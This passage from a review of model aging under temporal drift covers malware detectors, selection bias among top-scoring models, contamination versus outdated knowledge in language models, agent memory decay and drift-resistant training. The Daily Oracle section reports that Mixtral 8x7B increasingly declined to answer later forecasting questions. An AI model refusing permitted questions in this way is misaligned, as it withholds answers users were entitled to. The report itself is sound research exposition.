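Much of the same team later corrected the finding in the extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024). They tested Drebin and the neural network, now called DeepDrebin, on 259,230 apps and four later years instead of two. The table gives the F1 from cross-validation and the AUT for each year after training.

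| Detector | Cross-validation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Over four years, Drebin and DeepDrebin were level again. DeepDrebin led in the second year and Drebin in the other three, so the winner of a single temporal split would have depended on the test year. The gaps are only 0.02 to 0.04, far smaller than the decline from about 0.85 to below 0.40, and retraining the network might change them.

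The overall F1 scores of Drebin and DeepDrebin on the later years should differ by only about 0.02, because the paper's counts of false alarms and missed malware are very similar for the two detectors. The paper instead lists scores of 0.47 for Drebin and 0.36 for DeepDrebin, which would be a serious divergence.

Even when a test meets all three conditions, its results can depend heavily on how researchers collected the apps. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two collections that both meet the conditions and cover 2014 to 2018. All five detectors tested scored higher on the first. In the second, new malware families steadily replaced those in the training data, while the first showed no clear trend of this kind. The collections also came from different app markets, and an app counted as malicious if 4 antivirus programs flagged it in one but 15 in the other.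 The higher threshold may have left only the easier cases.

Dates are a source of error. Many researchers date an app by a timestamp in its code, which attackers can alter and newer development tools remove. Old malware also reappears years later. Chow and colleagues sampled apps from the same archive as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, using the same rules and date range. The 2025 sample contained more malware from familiar families for 2017 and 2018. Of the datasets they surveyed, 95% violated at least three of their recommendations.

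Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, also found that how much detectors decline depends on the collection of apps used to test them. On apps from 2021 to 2024, the monthly F1 of every detector they tested tended downwards, even though they updated the detectors every month. Some of the same detectors declined only mildly on one older collection and not at all on two others. The most accurate detector was never the one whose confidence best separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

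### Does a higher validation score predict a higher later score?

Developers still mostly choose the model with the highest validation score. The best reason to do so is the strong link that Miller and colleagues found, in *Accuracy on the Line*, between accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. On a chart of one against the other, models usually lie close to a rising line. The line is straight after a *probit* transformation, which replaces an accuracy by the matching point on the normal curve:

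Φ⁻¹(later accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy)

Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.92) is 1.41. If a is −0.5 and b is 1, models with validation accuracies of 90% and 92% would later score about 78% and 82%. Both models become less accurate, but the better one's lead grows.

One explanation is that many shifts are mild and a weaker model seldom gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) attributes this explanation to earlier theoretical work. If the stronger model is right in most cases where the two disagree before the change, it will probably be right in most such cases afterwards. This does not help with tied models, because neither is stronger.

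Teney and colleagues argue that the rising line is only one of several possible patterns. They build on a large study by Wenzel and others, which found three more. In a vertical pattern, models with the same validation accuracy have very different accuracies on shifted data, which is a sign of underspecification. In a flat pattern, all models do badly after the shift, however well they did before it. In the third, seen in some datasets, the two accuracies have no clear relationship. Teney and colleagues add an inverse pattern, in which the models that do best on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

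One study's main example uses images of tissue from different hospitals. The researchers took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, saving a version after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They made 24,000 more with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. For most of the ten networks, some models that scored lower on the hospitals they were trained on scored higher on a new one.

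The pattern almost disappeared, leaving a vertical line, when the researchers kept only fully trained standard models and plotted all ten networks together. They argue that earlier researchers missed inverse patterns because they had already discarded models with less than the best validation scores.

The new hospital tests a change of place, but three of the study's other datasets involve change over time. On abstracts of scientific papers, which models sorted into 172 subjects, models that did better on data from the training period clearly tended to do worse on later data. This held both between training methods and between versions of the same model. In predicting readmission to hospital, models that did better on the earlier data mostly did better on the later data too. The same was true for yearbook portraits, except among the most accurate models, where there was a small trade-off.

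The evidence from later years therefore mostly supports choosing a clearly better model over a clearly worse one, though one of the three datasets is an exception. It gives much less support for choosing among the top-scoring models, because the pattern in the yearbook data changed among those models. The inverse results also come largely from versions saved at different stages of training, and competing finished models might behave differently. A cautious developer could keep a few candidates that score slightly below the leader and compare them all on a temporal split.

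### The luck of the winner

The highest score in a group of models also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 2,000 test cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If a team tests 20 equally good models and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 91.3%, which is 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner will score about 90% on new cases, and the team may blame data drift for a drop that would have happened even if the data had not changed.

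Models tested on the same cases usually make some of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. If each pair of equally good models disagrees on a share d of the n cases, the part of the error in measured accuracy that differs between models has a standard deviation of about √(d/2n). Two independent models with 90% accuracy would disagree on 18% of cases, which gives the 0.7 points above. If each pair disagrees on 10% of cases, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and the best of 20 models looks about 0.9 points better than the group average.

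Real candidates aren't all equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the measurement error is 0.67 points. The genuine share of a lead is then, on average,

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.67²) ≈ 0.36

A model that scored 1.5 points above the group average is probably only about half a point better than average. A single final test on fresh cases removes this overestimate.

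In finance the same effect is called *backtest overfitting*. A backtest applies a trading rule to past prices to see what it would have earned. Investors often judge the result by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return minus that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of the returns. A worthless rule has a true ratio of 0, but a ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, or 0.45 over five years. If a researcher tries 50 unrelated worthless rules on five years of data, the best will have a measured ratio of about 1.0 on average. That is high enough to attract investors, but the rule's expected future return is no better than that of the safe asset.

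Data from more frequent trading hardly help, because the standard error depends on the number of years. To bring the best of the 50 results down to about 0.5, the researcher would need 20 years of prices, and the market may have worked differently 20 years ago. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the result, but a published backtest may include only the best one.

Chow and colleagues describe a related problem, "temporal luck", in which an arbitrary split between training and test periods happens to make a model look good. More test cases reduce the noise in a score but not this kind of luck. A developer who tries 20 models on the same temporal split will tend to pick one that suits those years. Testing on several release dates reduces the problem, especially when the developer counts how often each model won as well as its average score.

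### How far back should a comparison look?

At the time of release, a team may have only a few labelled cases from the current month but thousands from earlier years. As with choosing a training window, including older cases when comparing models reduces noise but adds bias if conditions have changed. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) proposes a method for choosing how far back to look.

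Suppose the team averages the k most recent periods. The error of that average, as an estimate for the current period, is at most

bias(k) + noise(k)

The bias is the largest difference between the current period's true value and that of any other period in the window. The noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. If there is one case per period, and the true value moves by at most Δ each period, the total is roughly

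(k − 1) · Δ + 1/√k

in units of one case's standard deviation. With Δ = 0.001, the best window is about 63 periods, for an error of about 0.19. Using only the latest case gives an error of 1, and using 1,000 gives 1.03.

Nobody knows Δ in practice, so the method estimates the bias from the data. It compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones, and subtracts the difference that noise could explain. Anything left over counts as bias:

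estimated bias(k) = the largest value, over all i ≤ k, of |average(k) − average(i)| − noise(k) − noise(i), or 0 if that is negative

The method then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. To compare two models, it applies the same procedure to the difference between their losses on each case.

Suppose model A beats model B by 4 points over the last month, with a noise allowance of 5, and by 1 point over the last year, with an allowance of 1.5. The two results differ by 3 points, less than the combined allowance of 6.5, so there is no sign that the older months bias the comparison. Over the last five years, however, B leads by 6 points, with an allowance of 0.7. That result is 7 points from the one-year result, and noise explains only 2.2 of them, which leaves an estimated bias of 4.8. Adding the estimated bias to the noise allowance gives 5 for the month, 1.5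 for the year and 5.5 for the five years. The method uses the year, which has the smallest total, and picks A.

With more than two candidates, the method compares them in a knockout tournament. Han and colleagues prove that the estimate from the chosen window is as accurate as the best window would allow, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In their experiments, they set one of the constants in the noise allowance to zero for simplicity, so they tested a slightly different version of the method from the one in the proof.

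The method was compared with fixed windows of 1 to 256 periods. One task was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, with only five validation papers a week. Another was to choose each month among ten models for predicting apartment prices in Dubai, using 211,432 sales over 16 years. The table shows the errors; lower is better, and the two rows use different scales.

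| Task | Adaptive | 1 period | 4 periods | 16 periods | 64 periods | 256 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning papers (weeks; error × 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Dubai apartments (months; mean squared error) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The best fixed window was 64 weeks for the papers and 4 months for the apartments. The adaptive method came close to the lowest error on both tasks, though it did not have the lowest on either. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well, but a team could not have known that beforehand. On simulated data with large changes and little noise, the adaptive method beat every fixed window.

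Han and colleagues judged each choice on held-out cases from the same week or month, so their method finds the model that is best now but does not forecast which will be best in three years. If model A's lead over model B has shrunk from 5 points to 1 over the past two years, the method may still correctly pick A, although B could be ahead by next year. Han and colleagues leave trends and seasonal patterns to future work. A team that plans to freeze its model can at least plot the difference in performance between its candidate models for each period to check whether the lead is shrinking.

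## Do large language models show the same pattern?

Large language models such as GPT and Claude learn from text that people wrote over many years. Each has a *training cut-off*, the date its training data end, so in principle its age is the time since that date. But ageing is harder to measure in these models than in a hospital model, because the training text may contain the test questions and answers, and because many products built on them can look up recent information.

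Researchers call a gap in time between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on *temporal misalignment*. According to Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that a language model got worse at predicting text from after its training period. Models can also do worse on text older than their training data. In *No News is Good News* (2021), small models were trained on web text from 2013, 2016 and 2020, and the newer the training text, the worse they did on an old news benchmark. *Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, which compares 28 models, reports that further training on the task did not make up for outdated pretraining text.

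### One model for each year of web text

Thomas and colleagues trained a small language model, with 411 million parameters, separately on each year of three collections of web pages. The longest collection runs from 2013 to 2025. Each model learned from about 8.2 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the researchers computed

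excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This is the ageing effect from the earlier decomposition, written for a loss, where higher is worse. Suppose a 2015 model has a loss of 3.10 on 2022 text and a 2022 model has a loss of 3.00 on the same text. The excess is 0.10, so the older model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than the newer one does.

In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was also greater for models trained on the past and tested on the future than for the reverse. One likely reason is that old pages stay online, so a collection made in 2020 still includes pages written in 2015.

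Some of the drift arose because Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two, and the mix of topics changed more sharply than in any other year. AI-written text probably added to the drift after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the drift had begun long before.

The experiment shows ageing in small models, each trained on a single year of text. Commercial models are trained on many years of text, so the researchers also compared models trained on all the web text up to a cut-off with models trained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the following year's general web pages and biomedical abstracts, but there was no clear difference for scientific preprints.

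Testing on the latest year's text correctly identified which of these two models would do better the following year in 97% of cases. On general web text, testing on five-year-old data identified the better model only 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. For the biomedical abstracts and the preprints, old test data still reliably identified the better model.

### Forecasting the next score

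Benchmarks usually report one average over questions from all dates. Thomas and colleagues tested whether scores listed by date would predict later scores better than this average. They ran 13 open models on 12 dated datasets, whose tasks included classifying patents, answering questions about company accounts and rating the severity of software flaws. They also ran six of the models in a "thinking" mode, in which the models write out their reasoning before answering, making 19 entries in total.

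Suppose a model scores 80, 78, 75, 73 and 70 on questions from five successive years. The average is 75.2, which is a poor forecast if the decline continues. *Persistence* simply repeats the latest score, 70. A straight line through all five scores predicts 67.7. *Simple exponential smoothing* mixes each new score with the previous forecast:

new forecast = α · latest score + (1 − α) · previous forecast

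With α = 0.5 and a first forecast of 80, it predicts 72.5. The table shows the average errors of these and three other methods, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Each method used only scores from before the period it was forecasting.

| Method | Basis of the forecast | Yearly error | Monthly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | All past scores equally | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Linear trend | Straight line through past scores | 2.76 | 1.53 |
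| Damped Holt | Smoothed trend that levels off | 2.36 | 1.39 |
| ARIMA | Regression on past scores and errors | 2.27 | 1.43 |
| Exponential smoothing | Weighted average favouring recent scores | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Persistence | Latest score only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | Large pretrained forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest score (persistence) cut the error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly scores. Chronos-2 did best at both, but its yearly lead over persistence was only 0.06 points. Methods that combine several recent scores did better on the monthly data, probably because one month has fewer questions and its score is noisier. Han and colleagues faced the same trade-off when choosing how far back to look.

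### When a better forecast leads to a better choice

A developer choosing between models needs to know how their future scores will differ. If every forecast is five points too high, the errors are large but the models are still ranked correctly. Thomas and colleagues therefore split each forecast error into a part shared by all 19 entries and a part specific to each one.

Without the shared part, persistence's monthly advantage over the historical mean shrank from 20% to 3%. Persistence was also worse than the historical mean for choosing the next month's model. Chronos-2 kept a 23% advantage and led to better choices. For yearly forecasts, both methods helped, and dated methods roughly halved the share of choices that fell more than two points short of the best available model.

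Pooled scores failed most clearly on a task in which models sort scientific papers into 172 categories by title. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical mean in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3 32B in thinking mode performed best in 10 of them. Llama had done better on the oldest papers, which kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it. The researchers found similar reversals between large and small models of the same family and between the thinking and ordinary modes of one model.

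These reversals may not be signs of ageing. The papers in that task date from 2007 to 2022, and Llama 3.1's training cut-off is December 2023. The models' ranking depended on the date of the questions, but both models may have been newer than every question. Many questions in the other datasets also predate the models' cut-offs. The forecasting results therefore show that scores change with the date of the test material, but they don't measure how fast a language model loses accuracy after release.

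Scores can also rise with time. Two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on later questions in StreamingQA, which covers news from 2007 to 2020, but worse on later papers in SCIDOCA, a test of matching citations to the papers they refer to. All of StreamingQA's questions predate these models, so scores may have risen because the training text covers 2020 more fully than 2007. On both tests, the most recent year's score was still the best single predictor of the next year's score.

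### Memorised answers or outdated knowledge?

A model may score lower on questions from after its training cut-off because its knowledge is outdated or because its score on earlier questions was too high. The training data may include test questions or text that gives away the answers, which researchers call *contamination*. The model can then recall answers to questions from before the cut-off but not to later ones.

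In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used the training cut-offs of GPT models as a natural experiment. The models' success rates on programming and mathematics problems from two websites were related to when the problems were released and how often they appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers took this as strong evidence of contamination.

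LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so evaluators can test a model on problems newer than its training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reword 400 of these problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on the original problems released after their training cut-offs than on earlier ones, but this drop was no longer clear on the reworded versions. For these two models, recall of the original wording is a better explanation than later problems being harder, because a drop caused by difficulty should have remained after the rewording.

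The same team found a similar contrast in questions based on scientific papers. When models filled in missing words from abstracts, three scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from after their cut-offs. When models answered multi-step questions that another model had written from papers, eight scored an average of 2.2 points higher on papers from after their cut-offs. Whether scores fall after a cut-off can therefore depend on how the questions are written, and a test that shows no fall doesn't prove that a model never saw the source.

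Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that scores and dates alone can't separate contamination from ageing. Suppose a forecasting model has an average squared error of 0.20 on questions from before its cut-off and 0.24 on later ones. Without memorised answers, its error might have been 0.24 in both periods, and contamination would explain the whole gap. Or its error might have risen from 0.20 to 0.24 even without memorised answers, because its knowledge became outdated. More questions would make both estimates more precise but would not favour either explanation.

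They also show that the second explanation is realistic. They scored five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's cut-off, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, even when compared with forecasts people had made at the time. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) attributes a fall in performance after the cut-off to contamination, partly because all its questions were built in the same way. Using the same method controls for question format, but outdated knowledge could produce the same fall.

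A small amount of leaked information can distort a score considerably. Suppose a model with no leaked information would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If a slight trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

### Looking for a jump at the cut-off

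Zhang and Stadie propose checking for a sudden drop in the score at the cut-off date. Knowledge should fade gradually, but memorised answers stop abruptly, so such a drop points to contamination. A second method compares the model with another that could not have seen the answers but whose knowledge fades at the same rate. Subtracting the second model's change over time from the first's leaves an estimate of the contamination.

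To test these methods, the researchers deliberately contaminated a model's training data. They trained two copies of an open model on 95 million tokens each, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. The documents included the outcomes for the first copy but omitted them for the second. Both copies gained recent background knowledge, but only the first could learn the answers.

The planted answers made no difference on questions with no documents and reduced the average squared error by 0.063 on questions with 64 documents each. At the artificial cut-off, the contaminated copy's score dropped by 0.052 and the clean copy's by 0.012. The method detected the contamination, but the contaminated copy's drop was about twice the true average benefit of 0.024 per question. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the contaminated copy learned to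 favour "no", which hurt its forecasts on later questions.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cut-off, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cut-off. Neither rate dropped significantly at the other dates tested, so the drops at the cut-offs are good evidence of contamination.

The results for forecasting are less clear. Four newer models showed no significant drop at their own cut-offs when compared with models from other companies. But the smallest drop those comparisons could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so most would probably have missed contamination as large as the researchers had planted. GPT-5.5 did show a drop of 0.078 when compared with archived forecasts by related models, but that comparison included only 60 questions from before the cut-off.

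Contamination and ageing can be told apart fairly well near a known cut-off. Over longer periods, this requires a comparison model whose knowledge fades at the same rate, and no test can fully confirm that the rates match. The cut-off may also be unclear. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models often have several partial cut-offs from different stages of training, which would spread one sudden drop over many months.

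Contamination does not explain all of the advantage of recent scores. On LiveCodeBench, Thomas and colleagues found that persistence had a 45% smaller error than the historical mean across 28 models. When they used only problems from after each model's cut-off, for both the forecasts and the scores being forecast, the error was still 39% smaller. Memorised solutions can't explain the remaining advantage, but changes in the difficulty of contest problems could.

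### Knowledge that is old before the cut-off

Two language models with the same official training cut-off may contain different amounts of information about the years just before it. Developers usually shuffle the training text, so a model is trained on pages from every year in random order. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training in date order, using models with 6 billion parameters. It tested the models on more than 7,000 facts that change over time, such as who coaches a basketball team in a given year.

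The shuffled model was trained on web pages collected between 2020 and 2024. It was most accurate on facts from 2015 and 2020, and close to chance on facts from 2024. Older facts recur in successive collections of web pages, which may be why the model did better on them. Several widely used open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, also did worse on more recent facts.

Models trained in date order were most accurate on facts from the year just before their training ended. Their final version matched the shuffled model on general language tests but retained less information about earlier years. It was also trained on pages from 2025, which the shuffled model was not, so training order may not fully explain its lead on 2024 facts. Even this version chose the correct 2024 answer from two options only about 58% of the time.

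The order of the training data may also affect how easily a model learns new facts later. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), a model with 110 million parameters trained in date order needed about 53 further training steps to replace an old fact, compared with 89 for one trained on shuffled data.

### Does search solve the problem?

If a model were only missing facts, giving it recent articles should fix the problem. Dai and colleagues tested this with Daily Oracle, 31,510 questions generated from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Each question asks the model to predict what an article will report. The table shows accuracy on the yes-or-no questions without search.

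| Model | Training cut-off | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7% | 60.4% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 58.7% | 57.6% | 55.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Unknown | 57.8% | 43.1% | 36.0% |

Gemma and Mixtral were less than a percentage point apart in accuracy on the 2020 questions and nearly 20 points apart on the 2024 questions. This resembles the divergence between prediction models in earlier examples, but it arose partly because Mixtral increasingly declined to answer. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, which is how Mixtral's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. A company that wants a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong might accept some of that decline in accuracy.

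Claude's accuracy was already falling before its cut-off. This may be partly because its training text contained little about recent events, as with the shuffled models, and partly because the questions were harder.

The researchers then let models use the five most relevant articles from an archive that ended before the answer was known. Recent articles generally improved accuracy, but it still declined over time. Outdated articles could lower accuracy. For example, Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with an archive that ended before its own training cut-off than with no articles.

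Finally, Dai and colleagues supplied the article that contained the answer, so the task tested reading rather than forecasting. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles. They conclude that the models' internal representations of language and the world had become outdated. That is possible, but they had no model trained on current data for comparison, so the later articles may have been harder to read or the questions worse. They had also switched to different models for generating the questions in late 2024. The results show that search helped these older models, but not how much of the remaining decline was due to age.

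### New versions under an old name

All of these comparisons keep the model fixed. The 2023 debate over whether ChatGPT had become worse was instead about OpenAI replacing the model behind a product name, which can change the answers even if the world and the test questions stay the same.

*The Moving Target* (2026) describes a way to measure such changes in open chat models. It gives three successive generations of each model the same 200 questions from each benchmark, with three different wordings of the instructions, and compares the changes in score with those expected from chance. The comparison with chance matters because a score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

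### Agents that change while their weights stay frozen

Some AI systems work as *agents*, which carry out tasks over many sessions and store notes about earlier ones. Even if the agent's language model never changes, its answers can get worse as the notes accumulate. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduce AgingBench to measure this. They write the agent's memory after session t as

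M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; θ)

Here H_t is the latest conversation, U is the procedure for updating the memory, and θ includes the language model and its instructions. The earlier proof that a frozen model can't get worse without data drift relies on the assumption that the same input always leads to the same prediction. An agent doesn't meet that condition, because its answer also depends on the memory M_t, which changes after every session.

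AgingBench separates four kinds of failure:

- *Compression*: the agent drops a fact when it shortens or rewrites its notes.
- *Interference*: the fact is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out, such as another client's budget.
- *Revision*: the agent answers with an old value after the user has changed it.
- *Maintenance*: the agent loses stored facts after an operation such as replacing its language model.

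The researchers tested ten memory systems on simulated conversations of 50 sessions. The table shows four of the systems, all using gpt-6-luna. The figures are, in order, the share of facts missing from memory at the end, the drop in accuracy on facts still stored, the share of changed facts answered with an old value, and the extra share of stored facts lost after a switch to a different model at session 30.

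| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the full record of past conversations (Naive RAG) | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| Edits its own notes (Self-managed) | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Rewrites its whole memory to a fixed length (Consolidating) | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |
| Extracts and searches short entries (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

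The system that kept every conversation lost no facts but often failed to find the right one. The system that rewrote its memory usually had the latest value of facts that had changed, but had lost almost all the facts that hadn't. A test that asked mostly about changed facts could therefore rank the two systems in the opposite order from a test that asked mostly about unchanged ones.

To find the cause of an error, Zhu and colleagues repeat the test with parts of the memory replaced by ideal versions. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly by itself, 70% when a perfect search finds the relevant notes, and 95% when it receives the relevant parts of the original conversations. Search then accounts for 20 points of error, poor note-taking for 25, and the model's use of the evidence for the last 5.

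A stronger language model helps only with the steps it carries out. Because the model wrote the notes in the self-managed system, that system lost 76% of facts with the older gpt-4o-mini but 9% with the stronger model. Interference in the system that searched full conversations was 37% with either model, because the search method determined which passages the model received.

For the same reason, a new version of a language model can damage an agent that worked well with the old one. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the agent lost an additional 64% of its stored facts. Haiku 5.5 discarded much more than Haiku 4.5 when it had to rewrite a memory to a fixed length, but it was not worse in general and kept more facts with self-managed notes.

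## Can the decline be prevented, caught early or repaired?

Testing candidate models on later records helps developers avoid choosing a fragile one, but making a model more durable requires changing how it learns. After release, developers can watch for signs of decline and retrain the model, though outcomes often arrive too late to catch the decline simply by scoring the model's predictions.

### Training methods designed to resist drift

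*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with twelve methods that might keep models accurate for longer, using five datasets and six tasks. Models classify yearbook portraits by sex, satellite images by land use, news headlines by topic and paper titles by field. They also use diagnosis and treatment codes to predict which patients will die in hospital and which will be readmitted within 15 days. For each task, the researchers trained models on the years before a cutoff and tested them on the years after it.

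Ordinary training ignores dates. Four of the alternatives are *continual-learning* methods, which train on the data in date order. Some of these also limit changes to parameters that mattered in earlier years. Five are *invariant-learning* methods, most of which treat windows of several years as separate sources and favour patterns that hold in all of them. Two others first learn from images without labels, and one averages a model's parameters at several points in its training.

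| Task | Ordinary training, own period | Ordinary training, later years | Best alternative, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits (accuracy) | 98.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% (parameter averaging) |
| Satellite images (accuracy) | 58.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% (parameter averaging) |
| Return to hospital (accuracy) | 73.0% | 61.3% | 66.4% (continual learning) |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.909 | 0.729 | 0.780 (invariant learning) |
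| News headlines (accuracy) | 79.4% | 70.4% | 71.2% (invariant learning) |
| Paper titles (accuracy) | 53.8% | 45.9% | 50.4% (continual learning) |

The last column overstates how well the alternatives work, because it shows the best of up to twelve methods, chosen using the later scores. Even so, the best method reversed only 57% of the decline on paper titles, the most on any task, and none on satellite images. No alternative beat ordinary training on more than three of the six tasks. The four continual-learning methods gained about 4 points on paper titles but lost about 10 on satellite images and about 0.10 in AUROC on hospital deaths. The researchers ran each method three times, and on portraits and hospital deaths the runs varied so much that leads of this size could be due to chance.

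The declines in the table are not typical either, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which models got substantially worse, then placed each boundary where the difference between the two sides was largest. Their abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average about 15% of the starting scores. Part of each drop also comes from harder data, and no training method could remove that part. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle estimated, as described earlier, that it was more than half of the drop for the portraits.

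### Guessing the next model from the last ones

A developer who updates a model every month builds up a series of parameter sets, θ₁ to θ_t, which might show where the parameters are heading. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested three ways of using such a series to build a model for the months ahead:

averaging: θ̃ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_tθ_t, with weights that add up to 1

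shrinking: θ̃ = α · θ_t, with α between 0 and 1

extrapolation: θ̃ = θ_t + α · (θ_t − θ_{t−1})

If a parameter was 0.30 last month and is 0.34 now, averaging the two gives 0.32, shrinking the current value by 5% gives 0.323, and extrapolating the change by a full month gives 0.38.

The researchers started each month's training from the previous month's parameters because two neural networks trained separately can behave identically even when their parameters are arranged differently, and averaging those parameters may produce a useless model. They also chose α using only past data, as a real developer would have to.

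Madaan and colleagues tried these methods on predicting and summarising news text and on four of the Wild-Time datasets. None consistently beat the latest model unchanged. Averaging usually made predictions worse, probably because it brought back outdated information. Shrinking helped on news text but not on the Wild-Time tasks. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model, and the ideal step, which the researchers found using future data, was often less than a full month and sometimes negative. An earlier method had extrapolated successfully, but Madaan and colleagues say it used text from the future period and tuned its settings on future data.

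Madaan and colleagues explain that, without assumptions about how data change, past data are consistent with any future. Suppose that in three successive years 60%, 65% and 70% of patients with a certain symptom had a disease. Next year's figure might be 75% if the trend continues, or 50% if a vaccine arrives. The records so far are the same in both cases, so favouring predictions near 75% will help in the first case and hurt in the second. The researchers conclude that the field needs explicit, reasonable assumptions about how data change more than it needs new algorithms.

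Regular updating helped. On news summaries, a model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than a model updated every month. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the old model typically assigned about 23% less probability to the correct next token.

### Preparing for the worst plausible year

Xiong and colleagues explicitly assume that future patients will resemble some mixture of past and present ones. Their method, ADAPT, first fits a separate regression to each past year and to the current one. It then forms weighted mixtures of these models' coefficients and keeps those that predict well on held-out current patients. It treats the remaining mixtures as plausible futures and picks the model with the smallest worst-case error across them.

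Suppose a model has one coefficient whose plausible values run from 0.4 to 1.0, and this year's value is 0.9. Keeping 0.9 could leave it off by 0.5 in a later year. Choosing 0.7 limits the largest error to 0.3 but makes the coefficient off by 0.2 this year. ADAPT makes the same kind of trade-off for all the coefficients together, while staying anchored to the current year's model.

The researchers tested ADAPT on Mass General Brigham's records of suicide attempts from 2005 to 2021. The table compares it with a regression on pooled data from all past years and with *maximin*, the very cautious method mentioned earlier. Each loss is a share of the amount by which a fresh model's AUROC exceeds chance.

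| Method | Fresh model's AUROC | Loss after two years | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

On these averages, an eight-year-old ADAPT model would have an AUROC of about 0.79, and a pooled model of the same age about 0.76. ADAPT also did better at a second health system, Duke University, where models trained on earlier years of Boston data averaged 0.800 on patients from 2020, against 0.771 for the pooled models.

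This is good evidence that developers can slow the decline, but only for one outcome and one family of models. All five methods in the comparison were regressions, in which a coefficient means the same thing every year and mixing across years makes sense. The inputs were groups of codes that covered both the old and the new diagnostic system, so the grouping had already removed part of the biggest change in the records. Xiong and colleagues scored the models only by AUROC, not by calibration. They accept that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures.

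### Warnings before the outcomes arrive

A hospital that predicts suicide attempts over the next year must wait a year to score this month's predictions. Until then, it can monitor only the model's inputs and output.

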